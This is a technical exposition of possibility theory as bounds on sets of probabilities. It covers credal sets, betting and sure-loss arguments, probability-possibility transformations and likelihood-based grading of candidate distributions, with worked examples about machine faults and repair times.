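The credal set of this distribution contains exactly the probability distributions that satisfy the engineer's three statements. For example, the interval from 3 to 8 months has probability at least 0.8, so the probability that the part lasts less than 3 months is at most 0.2, which is also the possibility of that event. In general, an event's possibility is 1 minus the minimum probability stated for the largest interval that it does not overlap. The largest such interval is enough because the intervals are nested, so the event does not overlap any of the smaller ones either.

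The converse also holds on a finite set of states, because the necessities of the nested α-cuts are lower bounds of this kind.

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, applies the same idea to a continuous quantity. Being told that Mary is young gives modest support for an age below 30 and much stronger support for an age below 40. Walley suggests a lower bound on the probability that she is no older than *w*, rising linearly from 0 at *w* = 15 to 1 at *w* = 40. Because the sets "no older than *w*" are nested, these bounds define a possibility distribution, in which ages up to 15 have possibility 1, age 30 has 0.4, and ages 40 and over have 0. Walley presents the numbers only as an illustration, and they would be quite different if the speaker meant "young to be retiring".

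When the sets are not nested, the result can fail. Suppose we hear that Mary is probably young and also that she is probably older than 10. In Walley's model, "under 10" and "over 40" then each have upper probability 1/2. But both can have probability 1/2 at once, so "under 10 or over 40" has upper probability 1, whereas a possibility measure would require 1/2. The result also fails for the bag with 30 red marbles and 70 blue or yellow ones. Red has upper probability 0.3 and blue has 0.7, but "red or blue" has 1.

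A set of distributions can have a possibility measure as its upper probability and still be smaller than the credal set of π. If we remove the corner (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) from the three-fault set and keep all weighted averages of the other three corners, every event keeps the same upper and lower probability, but the upper expected repair bill falls from 220 to 180 euros. The credal set of π is the largest set with those probability bounds, so replacing a smaller set with π can lose information that matters for decisions. Many other sets have no exact counterpart, so a possibility distribution can only approximate them.

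Infinite spaces need an extra condition. *Supremum preserving upper probabilities* (De Cooman and Aeyels, 1999) considers upper probabilities stated only for a family of nested sets and compares two ways of extending them to other events. Natural extension uses only what the stated bounds imply, while possibilistic extension also requires the result to be a possibility measure. The two agree if the stated bounds satisfy certain continuity conditions.

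An example shows why some such condition is necessary. Someone picks a whole number, and every set {1, …, *n*} has upper probability 0, however large *n* is. This is consistent if probabilities need only add up over finitely many events, as in Walley's theory. But a possibility measure would have to give each number degree 0, which would make the whole set of numbers impossible too.

### The complaint that the set is too large

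Possibility measures are simple, but their credal sets often include distributions that the person would reject. Walley notes that the gap between their upper and lower probabilities is usually wide. The repair time in the previous section could be anything from one to five hours, with its peak possibility at three. Its credal set includes certainty that the repair will take exactly three hours, and also a probability of 0.5 for exactly three hours and 0.5 for exactly four. A technician who thinks repair times vary smoothly would reject both.

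This follows from normalisation, which requires some state to have possibility 1. With finitely many states, the credal set therefore always includes the distribution that makes that state certain. Suppose the repair records show that at least one stoppage in ten comes from a fault other than a. The probability of a then lies between 0.6 and 0.9. No possibility measure can represent these bounds, since every event must have either necessity 0 or possibility 1.

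One remedy is to use two possibility distributions and keep only the probability distributions in both credal sets. Here the second possibility distribution gives a, b and c the degrees 0.9, 1 and 1, which only limits the probability of a to at most 0.9. This replaces the corner where fault a is certain with two new corners, (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1).

Destercke and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a generalised p-box. An ordinary p-box, or probability box, puts a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a quantity is at most *r*, for every *r*. It works well for questions about thresholds, such as whether a repair will take more than four hours, but poorly for questions about whether a value is close to a reference point. A generalised p-box can put both bounds on the probability of each set in any nested family, including intervals around a reference point.

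In the authors' example, an expert gives bounds for a biased die. The probability of 1 or 2 is at most 0.3, the probability of 1 to 3 is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the probability of 1 to 5 is between 0.5 and 0.9. Two possibility distributions represent these bounds:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the upper bounds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| From the lower bounds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

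The upper bounds give "1 to 3" possibility 0.7, and the lower bounds give it necessity 0.2, so together they recover the expert's interval. The two distributions together can also give tighter bounds than either alone. For example, "4 or 5" has possibility 0.9 in the first row and 0.8 in the second, but its upper probability is only 0.7, because "1 to 5" has probability at most 0.9 and "1 to 3" has probability at least 0.2.

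The mathematician Arnold Neumaier's clouds are more general still. A cloud combines an ordinary possibility distribution π with a lower function δ. The cuts of π must have at least a certain probability, and the cuts of δ must have at most a certain probability. If π and δ rank the states in compatible orders, the cloud is a generalised p-box. The two rankings can also conflict, so the bounds need not apply to a single nested family.

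These remedies cannot express every judgement. Walley considers someone who thinks that a football team will probably not win, but that a win is more probable than a draw and a draw more probable than a loss. The probability of a win then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and no single possibility measure can represent those bounds. A generalised p-box on "win" and "win or draw" can represent them, but it also allows probabilities of 1/2 for a win, 1/6 for a draw and 1/3 for a loss, which contradict the judgement that a draw is more probable than a loss.

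The complaint is therefore justified only when the person knows more than lower bounds on the probabilities of nested sets. If the engineer's three statements are all that is known about the worn part, the strange-looking members belong in the set, because nothing rules them out. Dubois and Prade see this as an advantage, since a single function can represent a large family of distributions without anyone having to assume their shape.

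### Necessity and possibility as prices

Someone assigning upper and lower probabilities needs to know what it means to choose 0.4 instead of 0.5. One interpretation uses de Finetti's 1-euro tickets but allows the buying and selling prices to differ. According to Dubois and colleagues, Robin Giles proposed this interpretation of possibility in 1982, and Walley and Gert de Cooman later took it up.

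In this reading, N(A) is the highest price the person will pay for a ticket on A, and Π(A) is the lowest price they will accept for one. Strictly, the person commits only to buying below N(A) and selling above Π(A). The technician will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket on fault a and up to 0.80 for one on "a or b". They will pay nothing for a ticket on b but will sell one for 0.40.

The rule N(A) = 1 − Π(not A) follows from how tickets work. Someone who sells a ticket on "not A" for 0.40 gains 0.40 if A occurs and loses 0.60 if it does not. Buying a ticket on A for 0.60 has the same results, so a selling price for one ticket fixes a buying price for the other.

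At prices between N(A) and Π(A), the model does not determine what the person will do, and Walley holds that either choice may be reasonable. Walley also warns against treating the two prices as bounds on a precise probability that the person has but cannot state. Every coherent pair of buying and selling prices corresponds to a set of probability distributions, but none of them has to be the true one. When there is a true distribution, as with draws from a bag of marbles, the set describes partial knowledge of it. The interpretation in terms of prices applies whether or not a true distribution exists.

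The fair-coin criticism of possibility measures also applies to prices. Someone who knows a coin is fair should be willing to pay up to 0.50 for a ticket on either side, but a possibility measure never allows positive buying prices for both an event and its opposite.

### The sure-loss objection

Critics of non-additive degrees of belief, including the statistician Dennis Lindley, argue that only probabilities are rational. The betting version is de Finetti's Dutch book argument, which rests on three premises:

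1. A person's degree of belief in an event is a price at which the person will either buy or sell a ticket on it.
2. A person who accepts several trades separately will accept them together.
3. It is irrational to accept a combination of trades that loses money whatever happens.

If the technician had to use possibility as a single price for both buying and selling, the argument would succeed. The technician would buy tickets on b and c for 0.40 and 0.20, and sell a ticket on "b or c" for 0.40. Any payout on the first two tickets would cancel the payout on the third, so the technician would lose 0.20 whatever the fault was. Using necessity as the single price would also guarantee a loss, because the technician would sell a ticket on a for 0.60 and one on "b or c" for nothing, then pay out 1 euro on one of them.

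The reply is to accept the second and third premises and reject the first, which demands one price for both buying and selling. Walley calls this demand the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. With separate prices, neither combination of trades can be completed, because the technician will not pay 0.40 euros for a ticket on b and will not sell a ticket on a for less than 1 euro.

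No other combination can cause a sure loss either. Let P be any probability in the credal set, so that N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. The technician buys tickets on A only at prices up to N(A) and sells them only at prices of at least Π(A), so each trade has a non-negative expected gain under P, and so does the whole combination. A combination with a non-negative expected gain cannot lose money in every state. The argument requires only that the credal set has at least one member, which normalisation guarantees.

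Coherence requires avoiding sure loss and also that no price be less generous than the person's other prices already imply. Suppose the technician sells tickets on b for 0.40 and on c for 0.20 but asks 0.70 for a ticket on "b or c". These prices avoid sure loss but are incoherent, because selling the two separate tickets for a total of 0.60 creates the same obligation. Possibility and necessity are always coherent, because some member of the credal set attains each bound on an event's probability.

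Coherence allows the buying price for a combined bet to exceed the sum of the prices for its parts. The technician will pay up to 0.80 for "a or b" but only 0.60 for a and nothing for b, because they have evidence that the fault is one of the two but not enough to put a positive price on b.

However, coherence does not require possibility measures. If the technician had stated only the selling prices of 0.40 for b and 0.20 for c, any price from 0.40 to 0.60 for "b or c" would be coherent. Maxitivity requires the lowest, 0.40. In this example, the separate judgement that a has probability at least 0.6 justifies that choice. Without such a judgement, applying the maximum rule would assume more than the person knows. The betting argument shows that possibility degrees are permissible, but the reason to use them must come from the kind of evidence available.

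A forced choice need not reveal a settled price, although a defender of single prices can point out that people often have to choose. A technician forced to either buy or sell a ticket on b at 0.20 must pick a side, but one with no preference might choose differently the next day. Norton, in *Not Bayes*, criticises the argument more generally and contends that its assumptions already contain the laws of probability. For example, under the first two premises, every ticket has one price and people can always combine trades, so the prices of separate tickets must add up.

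Lindley's 1982 argument uses penalties instead of bets. A person gives each event a number. Once the facts are known, a scoring rule penalises each number according to its distance from 1 if the event occurred, or from 0 if it did not. The penalties for different events are added together. Lindley considers it irrational to choose numbers when some alternative would receive a lower total penalty whatever happened.

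Suppose the penalty is the squared error and the technician reports the possibilities of a and "b or c", which are 1 and 0.4. Compare them with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2:

| Numbers reported | Total penalty if the fault is a | Total penalty if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.4 | 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 | 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The probabilities do better in both cases. Lindley's result covers other scoring rules too. As Molinari (2023) explains in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, a person can avoid being outscored in every case only if a certain transformation turns their numbers into probabilities.

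Possibility degrees can satisfy this condition only trivially. "b or c" has the same possibility as b, so c must have probability 0 after the transformation. "a or b" has the same possibility as a, so b must also have probability 0. The only remaining probability distribution makes it certain that the fault is a, so it no longer represents the technician's doubts.

Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers reworked Lindley's argument as a game in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* and reached a different conclusion. They found that measures that compute the degree of "A or B" from the degrees of A and B, such as those of fuzzy logic, are admissible even when penalties are added together. A measure is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. Since the squared penalty does allow such an alternative to the technician's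 numbers, the disagreement must depend partly on which scoring rules and comparisons a critic may use.

A more direct reply is that the penalty treats 0.4 as the technician's best estimate of whether "b or c" is true, but in the credal-set reading 0.4 is only the highest probability that the evidence allows. The lowest is 0, and the technician has not given a best estimate within that range. Lindley's argument therefore counts against offering possibility degrees as estimates of truth, but has much less force against offering them as bounds on probability.

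## Deriving a possibility distribution from a set of probabilities

The previous section started from possibility degrees and found the probabilities they allow. In practice we often have the probabilities and need the degrees. Suppose two workshops repair the same type of machine, and their records show how often each fault occurs:

| Records | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (first workshop) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
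| P2 (second workshop) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A technician who knows which records apply already has a probability distribution. Hose (2022), in *Possibilistic Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, advises against replacing a well-founded distribution with possibilities, because the results would be too cautious. A possibility distribution may still be useful if the technician doesn't know which workshop's records apply, or wants to combine the records with a colleague's verbal judgement, which is the kind of case Dubois and Prade have in mind.

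A possibility distribution covers a probability distribution P if P belongs to its credal set, so that no event has a probability above its possibility. This is a weak requirement, since total ignorance covers every probability distribution. Applying the principle of minimal specificity would lead to total ignorance, because the principle favours high degrees of possibility. Dubois and colleagues therefore reverse the principle. Long records already contain all the available information, and converting them can only lose some, so the best choice is the most specific distribution that covers P.

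### A single distribution

Number the states so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ. The optimal transformation gives each state its own probability plus that of every state after it:

π(i) = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ

For P2, fault c gets 0.1, fault b gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and fault a gets 1.

To see that π covers P, take any event and let i be its most probable state. The event contains only i and states after i, so its probability is at most pᵢ + … + pₙ. That sum is π(i), which is also the event's possibility.

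Suppose another distribution π′ covers P and ranks the states in the same order. The event "i or any later state" has possibility π′(i), because i is its most possible state. Its probability is pᵢ + … + pₙ, which equals π(i), so π′(i) is at least π(i). This holds for every state, so no distribution that covers P and has the same order is more specific than π.

The condition about order matters. If we rank b first, a second and c last, the same sums give a, b and c the degrees 0.8, 1 and 0.1. This distribution also covers P2 and is neither more nor less specific than (1, 0.3, 0.1), but its degrees add up to 1.9 instead of 1.4. In each total, the probability of the first state counts once, that of the second twice, and so on, so the total is smallest when the states are ranked from most to least probable.

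The differences between successive degrees equal the probabilities: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Someone who knows how the degrees were derived can therefore recover P2 exactly, but the degrees alone determine only a credal set, of which P2 is the most diffuse member.

When states are equally probable, the formula doesn't give a unique answer. Under P1, faults b and c are equally probable, so it gives (1, 0.4, 0.2) or (1, 0.2, 0.4), depending on which comes first. Dubois and colleagues give equally probable states the same possibility, which yields (1, 0.4, 0.4). This is less specific than either. For a fair coin, their rule gives both sides possibility 1, the same distribution as total ignorance. Hose instead asks the user to supply an order. If the user ranks heads above tails, heads gets 1 and tails gets 1/2.

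*Maximum-likelihood principle for possibility distributions viewed as families of probabilities* gives further support for the optimal transformation. It defines a likelihood for possibility distributions and shows that, for data that follow P, the optimal transformation maximises it. The transformation also agrees with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. With the order a, b, c, P2 becomes (1, 0.3, 0.1) and P1 becomes (1, 0.4, 0.2), so P2 has the more specific transform. P2 also has the lower entropy, 0.80 against 0.95 in natural units. Dubois and Prade report that whenever two distributions have the same order of states and one has a more specific transform, that one also has the lower entropy. George Klir had proposed choosing π so that its uncertainty equals the entropy of P, which assumes a common scale for the two. Dubois and Prade's result supports his intuition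 without that assumption.

Betting rates call for a different transformation, because they may be even only through ignorance. Dubois and colleagues follow Smets in supposing that a person whose evidence points only to a set of states splits the weight of that evidence equally among them when betting. Many states of belief then lead to the same bets, and the least committed of them is a possibility distribution:

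π(i) = min(pᵢ, p₁) + min(pᵢ, p₂) + … + min(pᵢ, pₙ)

Betting rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give degrees of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Fault b, for example, gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The last two degrees are higher than those in (1, 0.3, 0.1) because the bets may reflect less knowledge than frequencies would.

### Why dividing by the largest probability fails

Many authors have suggested a simpler conversion, which divides every probability by the largest one. The result is always normalised and keeps the ratios between states, but it may fail to cover the original distribution. For P1, it gives degrees of 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The possibility of "b or c" is then 1/3, which is less than its probability of 0.4.

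Dubois and Prade prove exactly when this happens with three states. An event that contains the most probable state has possibility 1, so it causes no trouble. A single state has degree pᵢ/p₁, which is at least pᵢ. That leaves only the event made up of the second and third states. Its possibility is p₂/p₁ and its probability is 1 − p₁, so the method fails when

p₂ < p₁(1 − p₁)

This can happen only if p₁ is above 0.5. The second state is at least as probable as the third, so p₂ is at least (1 − p₁)/2. If p₂ is also below p₁(1 − p₁), then p₁ must be above 0.5.

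P1 fails because its p₂ is 0.2, below the limit of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. P2 fails more narrowly, since its p₂ is also 0.2 and its limit is 0.21. Under P2, "b or c" has a possibility of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, which is less than its probability of 0.3.

The distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) passes the test. Division gives the degrees 1, 0.5 and 0.17, while the optimal transformation gives the more specific degrees 1, 0.4 and 0.1. Division can never give a more specific cover than the optimal transformation, because division keeps the order of the states and the optimal transformation gives the most specific cover with that order.

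With more states, the error can be much larger. Suppose the usual fault has probability 0.6 and forty rare faults have probability 0.01 each. Division gives "one of the rare faults" a possibility of 1/60, although its probability is 0.4.

### Two distributions at once

Now suppose the technician does not know whether P1 or P2 applies to a machine. The two records give these bounds:

| Event | P1 | P2 | Lower probability | Upper probability |
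|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| a or b | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| a or c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b or c | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The upper probability of "b or c" is 0.4, although b and c each have an upper probability of only 0.2. The upper probability is therefore not maxitive, so no possibility measure can match it.

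The upper probabilities of the individual states cannot serve as their possibility degrees here, even after rescaling. They give (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), which is subnormal, so its credal set is empty. Dividing by 0.7 normalises the degrees to (1, 0.286, 0.286). But "b or c" then has possibility 0.286, which is less than its probability under either P1 (0.4) or P2 (0.3), so the rescaled degrees cover neither distribution. Taking each state's maximum separately loses the information that b and c both reach 0.2 in the same distribution, where their probabilities add up.

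Dubois and colleagues transform each distribution first and then take the larger degree for each state. With b ranked above c, P1 gives (1, 0.4, 0.2) and P2 gives (1, 0.3, 0.1), so the result is (1, 0.4, 0.2). This covers both distributions and every weighted average of them, because an average cannot exceed a bound that neither distribution exceeds. Dubois and colleagues give the practical case of someone who has pooled two sets of data but lost the record of how large each set was.

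They describe the result as the most informative cover of all these averages, which is too strong when the two distributions rank the states differently. For example, the transforms of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) are (1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 1, 0.1). Taking the larger degree for each state gives (1, 1, 0.1), but (1, 0.7, 0.1) also covers both distributions and is more specific. We can find this tighter cover by using one order for the whole set instead of a separate order for each member.

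### Hose and Hanss's transformation

Hose and Hanss (2021), in *A universal approach to imprecise probabilities in possibility theory*, start from a set of distributions and a ranking of the states by plausibility. The possibility of a state x is the largest probability that any member of the set gives to the event "x or a state no more plausible than x". With the order a, b, c, the calculation for the two workshops is:

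| State | States no more plausible | Probability under P1 | Probability under P2 | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | b, c | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a | a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result, (1, 0.4, 0.2), needs no rescaling because the event for the most plausible state contains every state, so its probability is 1 under any distribution. The degrees depend on which distributions are in the set, so ruling out P1 or P2 would require recomputing the maxima.

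These are also the degrees in the three-fault example from earlier sections, whose credal set has P1 at one corner and P2 inside.

Hose proves that the transformation always covers the whole set and is the most specific possibility distribution that does so for the chosen order. The reasons are the same as for a single probability distribution. An event contains only states no more plausible than its most plausible state, so no probability distribution in the set gives the event a probability higher than that state's degree. If another possibility distribution covers the set and follows the same order, its degree for x is the possibility of "x or a state no more plausible than x", which must be at least as high as the probability that any distribution in the set gives this event. When the set has one member and the states are ranked by their probability, the method reduces to the optimal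 transformation.

The transformation never reverses the order, but it can give two states the same degree even though one ranks above the other. For example, if b has probability 0 under every member of the set, b and c both have degree 0.2.

### Choosing the order

Every order gives a distribution that covers the set, so a poor choice of order makes the bounds loose but not wrong. Hose and Hanss distinguish the possibilities, which are objective once the set and the order are fixed, from the plausibilities, which may be subjective. *Dominik Hose's PhD thesis on Possibilistic Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (2023) calls specifying the order "the main difficulty" in using the method.

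By default, Hose ranks states by their upper probabilities. For the two workshops these are (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), the same numbers that failed as degrees of possibility. The transformation uses only their order, so it doesn't matter that the largest is below 1. Faults b and c tie, so each gets the upper probability of "b or c", which gives (1, 0.4, 0.4). The technician can break the tie in favour of b, since b is more probable than c under P2 and equally probable under P1. The result is then (1, 0.4, 0.2).

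Hose illustrates the effect of the order with an urn of ten balls. Six are red, three are blue, and the last is either blue or green. There are only two candidate distributions, and the two orders give these degrees:

| Order, most plausible first | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green (the default) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Blue, green, red | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |

Both rows cover the candidates. The second row bounds the probability of red more tightly, at 0.6 rather than 1, but it allows green a probability of up to 0.7, when at most one ball in ten is green. Hose prefers the first row, the default, because its credal set is smaller. It takes up 7% of the area of all distributions over three colours, against 48% for the second row.

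The best order can also depend on the question. With repair costs of 100, 300 and 500 euros for a, b and c, the highest expected bill is 220 euros under both the two records and the degrees (1, 0.4, 0.2). If the costs of b and c are swapped, the highest expected bill under the records is still 220 euros, but the degrees give 260, because under them b can have a probability of 0.4. Ranking c above b changes the degrees to (1, 0.2, 0.4) and brings the bound back to 220 euros.

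Small samples can leave the order in doubt. If 100 repairs split into 70, 20 and 10, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 0.61 to 0.79 for a, 0.12 to 0.28 for b, and 0.04 to 0.16 for c. Since a has a probability of at least 0.61, "b or c" has at most 0.39, and the order a, b, c gives (1, 0.39, 0.16). These degrees are only as reliable as the intervals, any of which may miss the true value. With 1,000 repairs in the same proportions, the degrees fall to (1, 0.33, 0.12), closer to the (1, 0.3, 0.1) that exact frequencies would give. According to Dubois and Prade, Luis de Campos and Juan Huete require any such method to give a more specific distribution when the sample is larger.

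In the sample of 100, however, the intervals for b and c overlap, so c might be the more probable fault. Marie-Hélène Masson and Thierry Denœux therefore consider every ranking that the intervals permit and give each state the highest degree it receives under any of them. This is safer, but it raises the degree of c, and the computation grows quickly with the number of states.

### What the transformation loses

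The two records differ only slightly, but the credal set of (1, 0.4, 0.2) is much larger than the pair it came from:

| Event | Bounds from P1 and P2 | Bounds from the possibility distribution |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| c | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| a or b | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |
| a or c | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 |
| b or c | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |

The upper bounds for c and "b or c" stay exact, as do the lower bounds for their opposites, "a or b" and a, because c and "b or c" are the events that the transformation uses under this order. The transformation completely loses the information in the records that b causes one stoppage in five. With the original costs, the range for the expected repair bill widens from 180–220 euros to 100–220 euros.

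Using a second ranking can recover some of the loss. Ranking c first, b second and a last gives a, b and c the degrees 0.7, 0.9 and 1. If we keep only the probability distributions that belong to both credal sets, the probability of a is again between 0.6 and 0.7 and that of c between 0.1 and 0.2, while that of b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The resulting set is a generalised p-box, so representing it takes two possibility distributions.

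Merging the two possibility distributions into one undoes the gain. Taking the smaller degree for each state gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.2), which is subnormal. Hose proves that doubling these numbers and capping them at 1 is always safe when the two distributions share at least one member. Here that gives (1, 0.8, 0.4), which is looser than the (1, 0.4, 0.2) we started with.

Hose also gives a test for whether a set keeps all its bounds on events under the default order. For each state, the upper probability of the state alone must equal that of "this state or one no more plausible". The two workshops fail the test at b, where these upper probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Hose concludes that a set that passes must equal the credal set of π, but this holds only if the set contains every distribution within its bounds. The three-fault set with one corner removed, described in the previous section, passes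 the test but is smaller than the credal set.

Hose concedes that the transformation is not very useful without a specific reason to work with possibilities, but finds one reason, from statistical inference, very convincing. Martin (2025) reviews this use of the theory in *Possibilistic inferential models*.

### Continuous quantities

For a continuous quantity, we can rank values by their probability density. The possibility of a value is then the probability of drawing one whose density is no higher. If the density has a single peak, the α-cuts are nested intervals around the mode, the value where the density is highest. The α-cut has probability 1 − α, and no shorter interval has as much, because the density is higher everywhere inside the α-cut than outside it.

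Suppose repair times follow a normal distribution with a mean of three hours and a standard deviation of half an hour. Four hours is two standard deviations above the mean. Times at least that far from the mean, in either direction, have probability 0.046, so four hours has possibility 0.046. The 0.05-cut is the usual 95% interval around the mean. Dubois and colleagues consider the choice of 95% arbitrary and prefer that a possibility distribution keeps the intervals for every level.

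Dividing the density by its peak value is no more reliable here than in the discrete case. For the exponential distribution, it gives the optimal transformation. For the normal distribution, the result covers P but is looser than optimal, giving four hours a degree of 0.135 instead of 0.046. For the standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution, the result does not cover P. A value ten units from the centre gets a degree of about 0.01, while values at least that far away have probability 0.063.

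We could also rank longer repair times as more plausible. The possibility of a time is then the probability that a repair takes no longer than that, so the cumulative distribution function is also a possibility distribution. Hose shows that its credal set contains P and every distribution obtained from P by shifting probability towards longer times.

### When only the range, mean or variance is known

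Often the technician knows only a few features of the distribution, such as that repairs take between one and five hours and that the density rises to a single peak at three hours and then falls. The triangular possibility distribution from earlier sections, with degree 1 at three hours and 0 at one and five, covers every such distribution. Each α-cut leaves out the outermost fraction α of the range on each side of the peak. The density is lowest there, so each omitted part holds at most a fraction α of the probability on its side. The total probability outside the cut is therefore at most α, which is the condition for covering.

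If every time from one to five hours is equally likely, the probability outside each cut is exactly α, so none of these intervals could have a higher guaranteed probability. *Probability-Possibility Transformations, Triangular Fuzzy Sets, and Probabilistic Inequalities* uses such results to justify symmetric triangular distributions, which people had often chosen simply for convenience.

If the technician instead knows only the mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of values far from the mean. Values at a distance of at least *d* have total probability at most s²/d². If we rank values by closeness to the mean, Hose and Hanss's transformation turns this limit into a possibility distribution:

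π(v) = min(1, s² / (v − m)²)

If repair times have a mean of three hours and a standard deviation of half an hour, a four-hour repair has possibility 0.25. A lower degree would fail as an upper bound on probability, because a distribution with probability 0.75 at three hours and 0.125 each at two and four hours has this mean and standard deviation, and it gives times at least an hour from the mean a probability of exactly 0.25.

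The Camp–Meidell inequality gives tighter limits if the density is also symmetric with a single peak. The table compares what these kinds of knowledge imply about three repair times:

| What the technician knows | 3.5 hours | 4 hours | 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| Symmetric with a single peak, mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
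| Mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Single peak at 3, range 1 to 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Dubois and Prade say that, for symmetric densities on a bounded range, the triangular distribution gives much tighter bounds than these two inequalities. This depends on the standard deviation. In the table, the standard deviation is small compared with the range, and Chebyshev's inequality is tighter at 4 and 4.5 hours. If all times from one to five hours are equally likely, the standard deviation is about 1.15 hours. Chebyshev's inequality then gives 4.5 hours a degree of 0.59, while the triangular distribution gives it 0.25.

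Chebyshev's distribution also loses much of the information used to build it. Its 0.25-cut runs from two to four hours, and its cuts widen without limit as α approaches 0. Averaging the cuts' endpoints over all α gives two and four hours, so the credal set allows any mean in that range, although the technician knew that the mean was three. The credal set also puts no finite limit on the variance.

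If the technician knows only that repair times cannot be negative and have mean *m*, the loss is even greater. By Markov's inequality, times of at least *v* have probability at most *m*/*v*, which gives the possibility distribution min(1, *m*/*v*). Hose calculates that the credal set of this distribution allows expected values from 0 to infinity, so it loses all information about the mean. Hose concludes that possibility theory is poorly suited to knowledge about means and variances, and recommends methods that use such knowledge directly.

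## Grading candidate distributions by how well they fit the data

The technician with records from two workshops could not tell whether P1 or P2 applied to the machine, but one more repair would give some evidence. If the next fault is c, which has probability 0.2 under P1 and 0.1 under P2, then P1 fits the observation twice as well. We can then grade the distributions themselves, giving P1 degree 1 and P2 degree 0.5.

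The states are now candidate distributions instead of faults, and exactly one candidate is the true distribution. Here f(θ) is the possibility of candidate θ, while π is still a possibility distribution over outcomes.

### Relative likelihood

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and it lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A candidate with chance θ gives this result probability 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³, because 7 heads and 3 tails can come in 120 different orders. The relative likelihood of a candidate is this probability divided by the highest one on the list:

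f(θ) = P(data given θ) / the largest P(data given θ′) among all candidates θ′

| Chance of heads | Likelihood | Relative likelihood | Posterior from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.201 | 1 | 0.61 |

The last column shows each candidate's Bayesian posterior probability, assuming the three were equally probable before the tosses. This is the candidate's likelihood divided by the sum of all three, while relative likelihood is the same likelihood divided by the largest. The ratios between candidates are therefore the same in both columns.

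The factor of 120 cancels. If someone had instead tossed the coin until the third tail, and this had taken 10 tosses, the factor would have been 36 and the relative likelihoods would have been the same.

A degree of 1 means only that no other candidate on the list fits better. If we add a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, it gets degree 1, and the degree of the 0.8 coin drops to 0.75 and that of the fair coin to 0.44. For the same reason, eliminating the best candidate would require rescaling the others.

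### Why a set of candidates gets the maximum

So far, only single candidates have degrees. According to Ian Hacking's law of likelihood (1965), data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. Monney points out in *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) that this law does not cover hypotheses that combine several candidates, such as "the chance is 0.3 or 0.5", because such a hypothesis gives the data no definite probability.

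Dubois, Moral and Prade (1995), in *A semantics for possibility theory based on likelihoods*, and again in a 1997 journal article, based possibility theory on likelihoods. Dubois and Prade later restated the argument for taking a maximum. Let T be a set of candidates:

- **Upper bound.** The probability of the data given T is an average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so T's degree is at most the largest likelihood in T.
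- **Lower bound.** If a member of T is the true candidate, then T contains the truth. T therefore cannot be less plausible than any of its members, including the best one.

The two bounds coincide, so the degree of T is the largest likelihood among its members. The whole list is given degree 1, as in probability, so each likelihood is divided by the largest one on the list, which gives the relative likelihood. For example, "the chance is 0.3 or 0.5" has possibility 0.58, the larger of the two relative likelihoods.

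Each premise is plausible, but they rely on different ideas of what the degree measures. The upper bound treats it as the probability of the data given T, and the lower bound treats it as the plausibility of T given the data. With equal prior probabilities, neither of the corresponding Bayesian quantities satisfies both premises:

| Quantity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.5 | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
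| Probability of the data given the hypothesis | 0.009 | 0.117 | 0.063 | Lower bound |
| Probability of the hypothesis given the data | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.39 | Upper bound |

Adding the 0.3 coin to the hypothesis lowers the average in the first row, even though it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The second row sums the probabilities, so the combined hypothesis gets a higher value than either part.

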